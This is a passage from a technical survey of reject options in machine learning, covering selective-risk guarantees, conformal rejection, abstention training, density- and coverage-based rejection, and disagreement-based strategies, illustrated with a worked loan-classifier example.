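3. Find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This is an upper limit on the selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Continue with the remaining half of the range, for k rounds in all.

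The equation in the third step is

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j = 0, …, e

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Dividing δ by k allows for the fact that the procedure tries k thresholds. Suppose the bank holds out 1,000 loans and chooses δ = 0.05, so k is 10. If the classifier would answer 500 of them without a mistake, b is 1.05%. The bank can then be 95% confident that the selective risk at that threshold is no higher.

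The researchers used a stricter δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and is much harder, a ResNet-50 network with a target of 5% classified only 49% of the images, with an error rate of 4.7%.

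The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a useless one, because it is based on the held-out outcomes. A poor score leads to low coverage or a limit above the target. The guarantee requires future cases to come from the same source as the held-out ones. Like any limit on selective risk, it can hold even if every answer about a small group is wrong.

### Conformal rejection

Conformal prediction, which answers only when exactly one label looks normal enough beside earlier examples, also offers a guarantee without assuming that the probabilities are right. The user chooses ε, the share of cases in which the set of labels the method keeps may omit the true one. That isn't the error rate of the answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate for two classes from a simple observation: an empty set always omits the true label, and a set with both labels never does. Therefore

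ε = P(empty) + P(error | one label) · P(one label)

P(error | one label) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label)

Suppose that ε is 5%, and that 1% of applicants get an empty set and 50% get a single label. The error rate among the single labels is then (0.05 − 0.01)/0.50 = 8%, higher than the 5% the user chose. The bank can estimate this rate before any loans end, because it only has to count the empty and single-label sets.

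The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and new examples is equally likely. The 8% is an average over random draws of the past and new examples. It applies to an applicant picked at random from those who get an answer, and it would be the same even if all the mistakes fell on one small group.

In the practical version, the bank sets aside a fixed calibration set of h past cases. An unlucky set could make the true error rate higher than ε. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the true rate is no higher than ε, the bank has to run the method with ε reduced by √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)). With 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, the reduction is 5.5 percentage points, which is more than the 5% it is subtracted from. A reduction of only one point requires about 15,000 cases.

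Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also describe a version with a separate guarantee for each category, such as men and women or different age groups. Suppose the bank makes "large savings, small income" a category and has two calibration cases in it. The new applicant is counted along with those two, so at least one example in three will always look as strange as she does. That is well above 5%, so the system can't rule out either label and rejects her case as ambiguous. This result is sensible, but it depends on someone having thought of the category in advance, and forty features form 780 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations.

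### Learning to abstain during training

An integrated rejector learns when to give no answer as part of its training. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, build one by changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average of log q_y, where q_y is the probability assigned to the correct class. They replace it with

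log(k · q_y + q₀)

where q₀ is the probability assigned to abstaining, and all the outputs still sum to 1. It works like a bet. Money placed on the correct class comes back multiplied by k, money placed on a wrong class is lost, and money held back is returned unchanged. With C classes, Butt and colleagues prove that k has to lie between 1 and C. Below 1 it is best to hold everything back, and above C it is best to hold nothing back.

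With two classes, the optimum is Chow's rule in another form. If the likelier class has true probability p, and k·p is greater than 1, the best amount to place on it is (k·p − 1)/(k − 1), with the rest held back. In the paper's example, the model answers when its largest class output exceeds q₀, the amount held back. For two classes, this means p must be above (k + 1)/(2k). Setting k = 1.25 puts the cut-off at 0.9, the same as Chow's rule with d = 0.1. If the model estimates a 95% chance that the retired applicant will repay, it places 0.75 on "repay", holds back 0.25 and answers.

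The model has to learn p from examples, so there is still nothing to raise q₀ in a region without training examples. In the illustrative example, which has two features and three classes, the rejected points cluster near the decision boundaries. Butt and colleagues describe their method as dealing with epistemic uncertainty, but one would expect this pattern from overlap between classes, which is aleatoric.

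Their largest test classified 266,170 reports of problems with medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration as malfunctions, injuries, serious injuries or deaths. Abstaining on about 10% of reports raised accuracy from 94.68% to 97.23%. If the model abstained on exactly 10%, these figures imply that about 28% of the rejected predictions were wrong, over five times the overall error rate. The researchers split the reports at random and removed only exact duplicates, so the training data may have included near-copies of test reports. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar inputs. It also compared the method with a model that answered everything, so it does not show whether a plain threshold would have done as well.

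In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for language models. They tested TruthRL, which is trained to decline questions, against confidence thresholds applied to the model it started from. In training, TruthRL receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the researchers adjusted each threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions.

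At equal coverage, one system can have a lower error rate than another because it answers more accurately or because it is better at choosing which questions to decline. Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it declines 200 questions, including 170 of those 300. It then makes 130 errors in 800 answers, or 16.3%. If training corrects 40 of those errors, the rate falls to 11.3%, although the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

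Most of the gains from abstention training came from declining questions the original model would have got wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have answered 84.29% incorrectly. The figure was 84.64% for questions declined using a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about five percentage points on average.

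Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. At the same coverage, their models had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The user could change the coverage after training by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

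These results favour a separate threshold, but not the kind that needs the least computation. When the researchers used the model's own probability for its answer as the confidence score, the model would have got only 59.47% of the declined questions wrong. Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, and the version that beat TruthRL used a second, smaller predictor of whether an answer was correct, trained on the model's internal activity.

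## The view that lack of data should itself trigger rejection

Chow's rule weights losses by their probabilities, so it is only as reliable as the probability estimates. Safety engineers have long planned for estimates that turn out to be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* points out that some doubt remains about even a good estimate of the chance of failure, and that many safety measures guard against unidentified causes of failure. Varshney applied this thinking to classifiers.

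### Varshney's argument

Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes have known probabilities, and of uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harms. Standard training minimises average loss, which reduces risk but not uncertainty in regions without training examples.

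The usual reject option treats inputs near the decision boundary as doubtful. Varshney accepts this where examples are plentiful. Training then places the boundary where the classes overlap, so inputs near it resemble past cases of both classes, while those far from it resemble past cases of only one.

In a region without training examples, no data constrain the boundary, so an input's distance from it depends on the inductive bias. The retired applicant is 0.71 from the boundary on the "repay" side with weights (3, 3), 2.0 from it on the same side with (6, 0), and 1.0 from it on the "default" side with (0, 6). An ordinary borrower at (1, 1) is on the "repay" side in all three cases, at least 1.0 from the boundary. Varshney therefore advises against using distance to trigger rejection in such regions and wants a person to examine rare combinations of features.

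Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty because they think probabilities can express both. For example, the bank could average over the weights it doesn't know. If it considers every value of w1 from 0 to 6 equally likely, the average probability that the applicant repays is about 67%, and Chow's rule with d = 0.1 rejects her case without a separate test for missing data. But if the bank considers only values between 2.5 and 3.5, the average is 94% and the rule accepts. The bank can't tell from her records which range is right, so averaging replaces an assumption about the value of w1 with an assumption about its range.

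Varshney took the framework for the argument from Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four strategies:

| Strategy | Example in engineering | Varshney's counterpart for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Leaving out features that don't cause the outcome |
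| Safety reserves | Building a part to bear more than its expected load | Choosing a model that stays close to the best achievable loss under all plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | Electrical fuses | The reject option |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Software that warns its users, and open data that outsiders can audit |

A fuse makes a circuit safe because a dead circuit does little harm, but a classifier that declines to answer is safe only if someone else can decide in time. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that manual examination suits only slow decisions. A system that acts within milliseconds can at best stop in an orderly way.

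The recommendation also needs a definition of "rare". With forty yes/no features, almost every applicant has a combination of values that no past borrower had, so applying the recommendation literally would send nearly everyone to a loan officer. Designers need a measure of data support and a threshold for it.

### Distance from the training data

The idea of rejecting unfamiliar inputs is much older than Varshney's paper. Hendrickx and colleagues credit the term "distance rejection" to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson. Dubuisson and Masson's method estimates the density of training examples from all classes combined around an input, and rejects the input if that density is below a threshold. They contrasted this with Chow's ambiguity rejection, which they applied only to inputs that pass the density test.

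The simplest measure of support is the distance to the nearest training examples, often averaged over the k nearest. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records in which savings and income have a correlation of 0.98, and nearly all the records lie close to the line where the two are equal. The closest point on that line to the retired applicant is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 2.1, whereas a borrower at the centre of the records usually has a neighbour within 0.01.

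The measure requires few assumptions about the shape of the data, but it depends on the units of each feature, and irrelevant features add to the distance as much as important ones do.

Mahalanobis distance solves the problem of units by measuring how far an input is from the average in terms of the data's own spread in each direction. For two features with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the formula is

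D² = (x1² − 2ρ·x1·x2 + x2²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the retired applicant at (2, −1), this gives D² = (4 + 3.92 + 1)/0.0396 = 225, so D is about 15, although neither of her values is unusual alone. A borrower with both savings and income two standard deviations above average has a D of only 2.0, despite being farther from the average in straight-line distance (2.8 versus 2.2). D differs so much because the bank's records vary widely along the diagonal but have a standard deviation of only 0.14 across it, and the retired applicant is 2.1 from the average in that direction.

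However, Mahalanobis distance treats the records as a single oval cloud. If the bank's customers formed two separate groups, rich and poor, an applicant in the empty space halfway between them could have a distance of zero. If the records contained three past borrowers just like the retired applicant, her distance would still be about 15, while a nearest-neighbour measure would find them.

Measuring the distance to the centre of each class separately helps with the first problem. *A belief classification rule for imprecise data* describes a classifier that does this. It treats objects too far from the others as outliers and can assign a hard case to a set of several classes.

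Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure call the region where a model has enough supporting data its applicability domain, and they treat predictions outside it as unreliable. Leverage, one of their usual measures of whether a compound lies inside the domain, is the squared Mahalanobis distance on a different scale.

Some classifiers already take distance into account when they calculate confidence. A prototype-based classifier stores a few typical examples, or prototypes, and gives each input the class of the nearest one. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, describe a measure based on the squared distances to the nearest prototype of the chosen class (d₁) and of any other class (d₂). Written so that higher means more certain, it is

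(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Suppose the bank's prototypes are (1, 1) for "repay" and (−1, −1) for "default". The ordinary borrower at (0.5, 0.5) and the retired applicant had the same logistic score, and d₂ − d₁ is 4 for both. But d₂ + d₁ is 5 for the ordinary borrower and 14 for the retired applicant, so their certainties are 0.80 and 0.29. A single threshold on certainty can therefore accept the ordinary borrower and reject the retired applicant. But a rejection doesn't reveal its cause, because certainty is low both near the boundary and far from all the prototypes.

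### Counting combinations

Support can also be a count of the training examples that share an input's values. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed this approach for checking a dataset before training. They call the count "coverage", not to be confused with the share of inputs a classifier answers.

Asudeh and colleagues give a precise definition of a rare feature combination. They define a pattern as a set of fixed values for some features, with the others left open, such as "high savings, low income, anything else". A pattern is uncovered if fewer records match it than a minimum the user sets. If a pattern is uncovered, so is every narrower version of it, which makes a complete list long and repetitive. They therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which fall below the minimum but would reach it if any one of their fixed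 values were dropped. If the bank has thousands of borrowers with high savings, thousands with low incomes and three with both, the combination is a maximal uncovered pattern.

Asudeh and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 30 examples, a rule of thumb from survey statistics. That is not many for judging a classifier, because even if it classified all 30 correctly, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

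Listing all the maximal uncovered patterns can be impossible in practice. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset with as many yes/no features as records, and with 20 records it has 184,776 such patterns. A reject option is easier to compute because it only requires checking one applicant at a time. With forty features, each applicant has 780 pairs of values and 9,880 triples to look up.

But the more combinations the bank checks, the more often it will find a rare one. If each of the 780 pairs were rare for one applicant in a thousand, and rare pairs occurred independently, 54% of applicants would have at least one. If the bank sent all of them to a person, it would be sending most applicants, so it has to decide which combinations matter. Asudeh and colleagues also rely on a human expert to choose the features and discard patterns that can't occur or don't matter, such as teenagers with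 graduate degrees. For a reject option, though, an impossible combination is a good reason to send the applicant to a person, because someone probably entered the data incorrectly.

Numerical features add another difficulty, because the bank has to sort them into ranges before counting. Suppose it splits both savings and income at the average, and the two follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.98. About 320 of its 10,000 borrowers would then have above-average savings and below-average income. Nearly all of them would be close to the average on both features, but they would give the retired applicant's combination more than ten times the required count. If the bank instead used three ranges per feature, with cutoffs half a standard deviation above and below the average, her combination would have a count of about zero.

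Uncovered patterns can also guide the collection of new data. One new record can cover several patterns, so Asudeh and colleagues look for the smallest set of additional records that would cover all the important ones. They studied records of criminal defendants used to build a tool for predicting reoffending, and found that a classifier could be acceptably accurate on a random test set but do badly on minority groups. Adding data for the uncovered groups improved its accuracy on them.

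Software testers have used similar counts for longer. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measure the combinatorial coverage of a set of tests as the share of possible pairs, triples or larger combinations of settings that appear in at least one test. One appearance may be enough to expose a fault that occurs every time, but one past borrower's record is weak evidence of how often similar borrowers will repay.

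### A tree that finds empty regions

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, combined the ideas of density and counting, mainly for machines such as robots and vehicles. In one of their examples, a classifier used readings from two distance sensors to decide whether a robot should turn sharply right. Its training examples covered only a small part of the possible readings. Its accuracy was almost 100% on those examples but only 66% on test cases, and it was highly confident even where it had no training examples.

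Their method divides the input space into boxes and scores each one for data support. To find the sparse boxes, they imagine a second set of points spread evenly over the whole space and build a decision tree that separates the real training examples from the imaginary points. Boxes with mostly imaginary points are sparse. Generating enough imaginary points would be impractical with many features, so the method only calculates how many fall in each box. If a cut divides a box in half, each half gets half the imaginary points.

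At each step, the program gives the current box as many imaginary points as it has real examples. It measures how mixed a box is by its Gini index, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of points that are real. The index starts at 0.5, and the program chooses the cut with the highest value of

feature importance × relative width of the box × drop in the Gini index

The first two factors favour cuts on features that matter and along which the box is still wide.

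Suppose the bank's records are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square. A cut at average savings puts half the real examples and half the imaginary points on each side, so the Gini index doesn't drop. Gu and Easwaran anticipated this problem, and their program stops only after several cuts in a row have barely lowered the index. When it next cuts the high-savings half at average income, nearly all the real examples fall on the high-income side, and the index drops from 0.50 to 0.33. This second cut isolates the box for high savings and low income, which contains almost no real examples.

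The score of a finished box is

S = Σ fᵢ · n / (n + wᵢ · N/d), summed over all features i

where n is the number of training examples in the box, wᵢ is its width on feature i as a share of the full range, fᵢ is the feature's importance, N is the total number of examples and d is the number of features. With 10,000 records and two equally important features, the box for high savings and high income holds about 5,000 examples and scores 5,000/(5,000 + 2,500) = 0.67. If the box for high savings and low income holds three examples, it scores 0.001.

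For classification, the system answers only if both the classifier's confidence and the support score exceed their thresholds. Gu and Easwaran kept the confidence test because accuracy also depends on distance from the boundary, and because a classifier can be right in a sparse box. They tested whether support adds anything by taking only predictions with at least 90% confidence and comparing those above and below the support threshold. The results for two neural networks were:

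| Task | Support threshold | Accuracy above it | Accuracy below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis, 30 features | 0.2 | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| | 0.4 | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| | 0.6 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Robot navigation, 24 sensors | 0.3 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| | 0.6 | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| | 0.9 | 93.1% | 92.4% |

At the lowest breast cancer threshold, the poorly supported predictions below it were 6.5 percentage points less accurate than those above it, although their average confidence was almost the same (99.0% compared with 99.6%). If a manual review costs a tenth as much as an error, the predictions below the threshold are worth reviewing because they were wrong 15.1% of the time, but those above it, which were wrong 8.6% of the time, are not. On the robot task, both groups had error rates below 10%, so neither would be worth reviewing.

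So support provided useful information about the cancer cases but very little about the robot. Even for cancer, the advantage shrank to 1.3 points at the middle threshold. With a support vector machine in place of the network, the poorly supported predictions were slightly more accurate than the well-supported ones at one of the six settings. Rejecting the poorly supported 24% of confident cancer predictions would also discard between five and six correct answers for every wrong one. Gu and Easwaran drew their test cases at random from the same datasets as the training examples, so few of them can have been as isolated as the retired applicant. They also limit the method to tables with few features, and whether any measure of support works in high dimensions is a separate question.

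### The optimal combination

Gu and Easwaran chose their two separate thresholds by judgement. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to combine confidence and density from a statement of the costs. They assume that a classifier receives a mixture of ordinary inputs, from the same source as its training data, and out-of-distribution inputs, from a different source. A designer wants to avoid three things, each with its own cost:

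- answering an ordinary input wrongly, with cost a
- rejecting an ordinary input, with cost c_in
- answering an out-of-distribution input at all, with cost c_out

The three costs add up to 1, and they also reflect how common each kind of input is. Let f_in(x) and f_out(x) be the densities of the two kinds at input x, and let p(x) be the probability of the likeliest class among ordinary inputs there. The expected costs at x are

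answering: a · f_in(x) · (1 − p(x)) + c_out · f_out(x)
rejecting: c_in · f_in(x)

As in the proof of Chow's rule, the best policy takes the cheaper option at every input. Dividing by f_in(x) gives the condition for rejection:

a · (1 − p(x)) + c_out · f_out(x)/f_in(x) > c_in

When c_out is 0, the optimal rule reduces to Chow's rule with d = c_in/a. When a is 0, it depends only on density. The optimal rule can also be read as a confidence threshold that rises as an input becomes less typical of the training data.

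If a = 0.80, c_in = 0.08 and c_out = 0.12, an input with 95% confidence has a confidence term of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. This is below c_in, so Chow's rule with d = 0.1 accepts the prediction. If the input is equally likely under both sources, the density ratio is 1 and the total is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. This is above c_in, so the combined rule rejects the input. At this level of confidence, it rejects any input whose density ratio is above one third.

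To apply the rule to its own applicants, the bank has to assume how unfamiliar applicants are distributed. Suppose they are spread evenly over a square from −4 to 4 on both features, while ordinary applicants follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.98. The ordinary borrower at (0.5, 0.5) then has a density ratio of about 0.02, so the classifier gives an answer. The retired applicant's ratio is more than 10⁴⁰. It is that large because of the bell curve assumption, but a far smaller ratio would still lead to rejection.

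The derivation assigns a loss of c_out to every answer to an out-of-distribution input, whether or not the answer is right. This makes sense when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane, because no available answer is correct. The retired applicant, however, will either repay or default, so one of the answers is correct. If 95% were her true probability of repaying, answering would still have the lower expected loss, as Chow's proof shows. In her case, the density term is a penalty for doubt about the 95%, and the derivation doesn't establish how large that penalty should be.

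### When confidence ranks cases backwards

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that thresholding confidence can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing from the training data, which researchers call the open-set setting. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide all its probability between those two, even for a picture of a fox. If a picture has an 80% chance of showing a fox, 19% a cat and 1% a dog, the classifier's ideal confidence in "cat" is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 95%. For a blurred picture that is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog, its ideal confidence is 60%. A threshold of 90% therefore accepts the first picture, which is probably a fox, and rejects the second, which is certainly a cat or a dog.

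In their example, all the known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, a classifier that has learned them perfectly has a confidence of 10% whether the chance of the unknown class is 1% or 99%, so no confidence threshold can separate the two cases. The result doesn't show how often such cases occur.

A serious weakness of the combined rule is that designers rarely know what out-of-distribution inputs will look like, so they can't calculate f_out. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the density ratio with scores derived from a neural network's internal activity. They tested the modified rule on images, half of them from other sources, and measured the combined cost averaged over different rejection rates.

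One version of their rule scored how poorly the classifier's internal representation of an image fitted the pattern of the training images. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, its loss was lower than that of plain confidence on five of eight sets of unfamiliar images and higher on the other three. A version that used the overall size of the internal signals did worse than plain confidence on all eight. The formula is optimal only with the correct densities, and using poor estimates can be worse than ignoring density.

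### Systems that use both tests

In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, the researchers tried out their combination of a confidence test and a distance test on a classifier that names the type of attack behind suspicious login activity. They added artificial attacks of five types to real login records, then removed one type at a time from the training data and checked whether the system rejected it:

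| Type removed from training | Rejected by the confidence test alone | Rejected with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10% | 93% |
| Brute force | 25% | 30% |
| Credential use | 0% | 30% |
| Misconfiguration | 3% | 20% |
| Low-and-slow access | 0% | 3% |

The distance test made a large difference for reconnaissance, in which an intruder logs on to many unfamiliar computers within two hours. It was almost useless for low-and-slow access, in which an intruder makes a few quiet logons at night. The system labelled 83% of those attacks as expected activity. An input can differ from the training data in an important way and still be close to it if the features don't record the difference. On attacks of known types and ordinary activity, the two tests together rejected 22.5% of cases and raised accuracy on the rest from 87% to 91%.

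*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) covers unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as a new aircraft variant. A better classifier doesn't solve the problem of wrongly accepting them. When the researchers replaced an older network with a stronger one on aircraft photographs, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among unknown aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, the share it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

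The EGUR-A system checks whether the predicted class has support near the input. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest training examples of that class and compares this with the distance to other classes. It also checks how many of the closest examples belong to the predicted class and how clearly that class's centre is the nearest. Only the weakest result counts, so a good score on one check can't make up for failing another. EGUR-A then combines this result with a measure of how well the input fits the training data as a whole.

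Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain confidence threshold, adjusted so that both rejected the same share of known inputs:

| Images | Known inputs rejected | Confident unknowns accepted, confidence threshold | Confident unknowns accepted, EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 24% | 84.7% | 33.6% |

Distance to the predicted class was necessary but not sufficient. On the aircraft photographs, a version that used only this distance accepted 54% of the confident unknowns, although it also rejected far fewer known aircraft. Much of the improvement came from checking the fit with the training data as a whole. An existing method that relies mainly on that check accepted 9.7% of confident unknown aircraft and 36.0% of confident unknowns from ImageNet, close to EGUR-A's results. Rejecting so many unknowns also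 meant that EGUR-A gave correct answers for only 27% of known aircraft.

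## The view that disagreement among plausible models should decide

A density test can reject applicants whose predictions are not really in doubt. An applicant at (3, 0.5), with very large savings and a slightly above-average income, has a Mahalanobis distance of about 12.6, almost as high as the retired applicant's 15. But the models with weights (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6) all predict that this applicant will repay, whereas they disagree about the retired applicant. A third view of rejection is that a classifier should answer only where all the models that fit the training data agree.

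This view targets epistemic uncertainty directly. If two models fit the records equally well but give opposite answers, the records aren't enough to determine which answer is right. The designer needs to choose a set of candidate models and find a way to search it, but doesn't need to define a distance between applicants.

### Answering only when every consistent model agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) works out the theory for data without noise. The version space is the set of all functions in a chosen family that classify every training example correctly. The disagreement region contains every input on which at least two of those functions differ. The paper's consistent selective strategy picks any function from the version space, uses it outside the disagreement region and rejects every input inside it.

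If the true function belongs to the family, the strategy makes no errors on the cases it accepts. The true function classifies every training example correctly, so it is in the version space, and when all the members agree on a label, that label is correct. This guarantee covers each accepted applicant, whereas the limits on selective risk in Chow's tradition are averages, which can hide a high error rate in a small group.

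El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with a guarantee of zero errors can answer more inputs. If another strategy answers "repay" for an applicant on whom two consistent functions disagree, its answer could be wrong, because the function that predicts default could be the true one and would have produced exactly the same records.

For a finite family, coverage is at least

1 − (1/m) · (0.69 · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ))

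with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of functions in the family and |X| is the number of possible inputs. Take the four types of applicant from Mitchell's argument, with savings and income each high or low, and allow all 16 ways to label them. With δ = 0.05, 100 loans guarantee a coverage of 94%, and 1,000 loans guarantee 99.4%. The strategy simply answers for the types it has seen, and any type still missing after many loans must be rare. With forty yes/no features and no restriction on the functions, |X| is 1.1 trillion and the formula guarantees nothing.

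There are infinitely many linear classifiers, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a data distribution for which the strategy's coverage stays at zero no matter how many training examples it has. The two-feature example comes close to this. If every past borrower had exactly equal savings and income, the weights (−20, 21) would classify all of them correctly, yet predict default for an ordinary borrower at (1, 0.9). More extreme weights can reverse the answer for anyone whose savings and income differ at all, so the strategy would reject all such applicants. If the bank assumes that neither weight is negative, the strategy accepts the borrower at (1, 0.9) and the applicant at (3, 0.5), but still rejects the retired applicant. Coverage also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they come from a finite mixture of bell curves, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow, though the number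 of examples needed rises steeply with the number of features.

A program can check whether linear classifiers disagree without listing the version space. It adds the new applicant to the records with the label "repay" and tests whether a linear boundary can separate the classes, then repeats the test with the label "default" instead. If both labels allow a separating boundary, the program rejects the case, and if only one does, it assigns that label.

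The rejected cases are also the ones whose outcomes would be most informative. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) describes using a selective classifier to choose which examples to label next. If there is no noise and the bank lends to the retired applicant and she repays, the bank can discard every pair of weights with w1 below 2.

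In real loan data, two borrowers with identical finances can have different outcomes, in which case no function classifies every record correctly and the version space is empty. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the strategy to this case by keeping the functions whose training error is close to the lowest. The test can be pictured as forcing the opposite answer on an input and measuring how much the training error rises. Forcing "default" on the retired applicant barely raises the error, while forcing it on a borrower at (1, 1) makes the model wrong about many others. Exact calculation is impractical, but an approximation built from support vector machines consistently did better than rejection by distance from the boundary. The guarantee is weaker in this case, because the accepted answers match, with high probability, those of the best function in the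 family, which can itself be wrong.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Strict unanimity can greatly reduce coverage. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead allow a small error rate, and guarantee that errors stay within it even if the new inputs come from a completely different population or an adversary.

Training data alone can't support such a guarantee. A classifier that is right about 99.9% of ordinary applicants is still wrong about some kind of applicant, and a new population might consist mostly of that kind. The method therefore also uses a batch of new inputs without labels, which show where the new cases are concentrated. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

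1. Train a classifier h on the labelled records.
2. Search the family for a rival that agrees with h on every training record but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which h and the rival disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no such rival exists.

The true function agrees with h on every training record, so it is always a possible rival. When the search stops, it can therefore disagree with h on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. Each round rejects more than that fraction, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

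Suppose the bank opens a branch in a retirement town, where a fifth of applicants resemble the retired applicant. If h has the weights (3, 3), a rival with the weights (0, 6) agrees with it about past borrowers but not about that fifth, so Rejectron rejects those applicants. At an ordinary branch, where one applicant in a thousand is like her and ε is 1%, the disagreement is too small to trigger a rejection, and Rejectron may accept h's answer. Because Rejectron limits the total number of errors, it can leave a very small group with wrong answers.

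The guarantee takes a lot of data. With n labelled records and n unlabelled new inputs, and with probability 1 − δ, the method rejects at most a share ε* of ordinary inputs and gives wrong answers to at most 2ε* of the new ones, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. It is 3 for linear classifiers with two features. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are 16% and 32%. With a million of each, they fall to 1.9% and 3.7%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can do much better. For those families, halving the errors and rejections takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

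The limit on how many new applicants the method rejects also depends on how much they differ from the old ones. It is the share of ordinary applicants the method rejects plus the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the smallest share of the old population that one would have to replace to obtain the new one. If the retirement town differs from the bank's records by 20%, the method may reject an additional 20% of applicants there, and if the populations don't overlap, it may reject everyone. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant of the method on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals, and it rejected mostly capitals.

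Step 2 can also take too much computing to be practical, even for simple families. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) avoids this for linear classifiers whose training inputs follow a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) covers more families. Its algorithm looks for simple formulas whose values are much larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs, rejects the inputs responsible, and repeats. For classifiers made of many "if these conditions hold, predict repay" rules, running time improves exponentially. But that result assumes that every combination of yes/no features is equally common in training, which rules out the correlations that make some combinations rare.

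Noise severely weakens these guarantees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' limit on errors includes at least twice the training error of the best classifier, divided by the share of ordinary inputs the designer is willing to reject. If the best classifier misclassifies 5% of past loans and the bank will reject 10% of ordinary applicants, the limit is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asked whether accepting or rejecting a whole test set at once is easier than deciding on each input separately. They proved that it isn't when nothing is known about the training distribution. A method that rejects a whole test set must have some way to distinguish it from the training data. By applying the method repeatedly to different parts of the input space, a program can find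 the regions with many more test inputs than training inputs and reject only those. For linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing problem in learning theory that had no known efficient solution at the time. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request correct labels for inputs it chooses. A bank could ask a lending expert to assess invented applicants, but it couldn't observe whether they would have repaid.

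### Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes and ensembles

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset, so practical methods weight or sample them. A Bayesian neural network begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, and shifts it towards weights that explain the training labels well. It then averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

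Here D is the training data, w is a full set of weights, and p(w | D) is the probability of those weights after training.

An exact calculation is possible only for the simplest networks. One approximation, variational inference, usually gives each weight its own independent bell curve, which doubles the number of values to learn. Another, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws many sets of weights from a distribution closer to the correct one, but takes much more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the best reference calculations.

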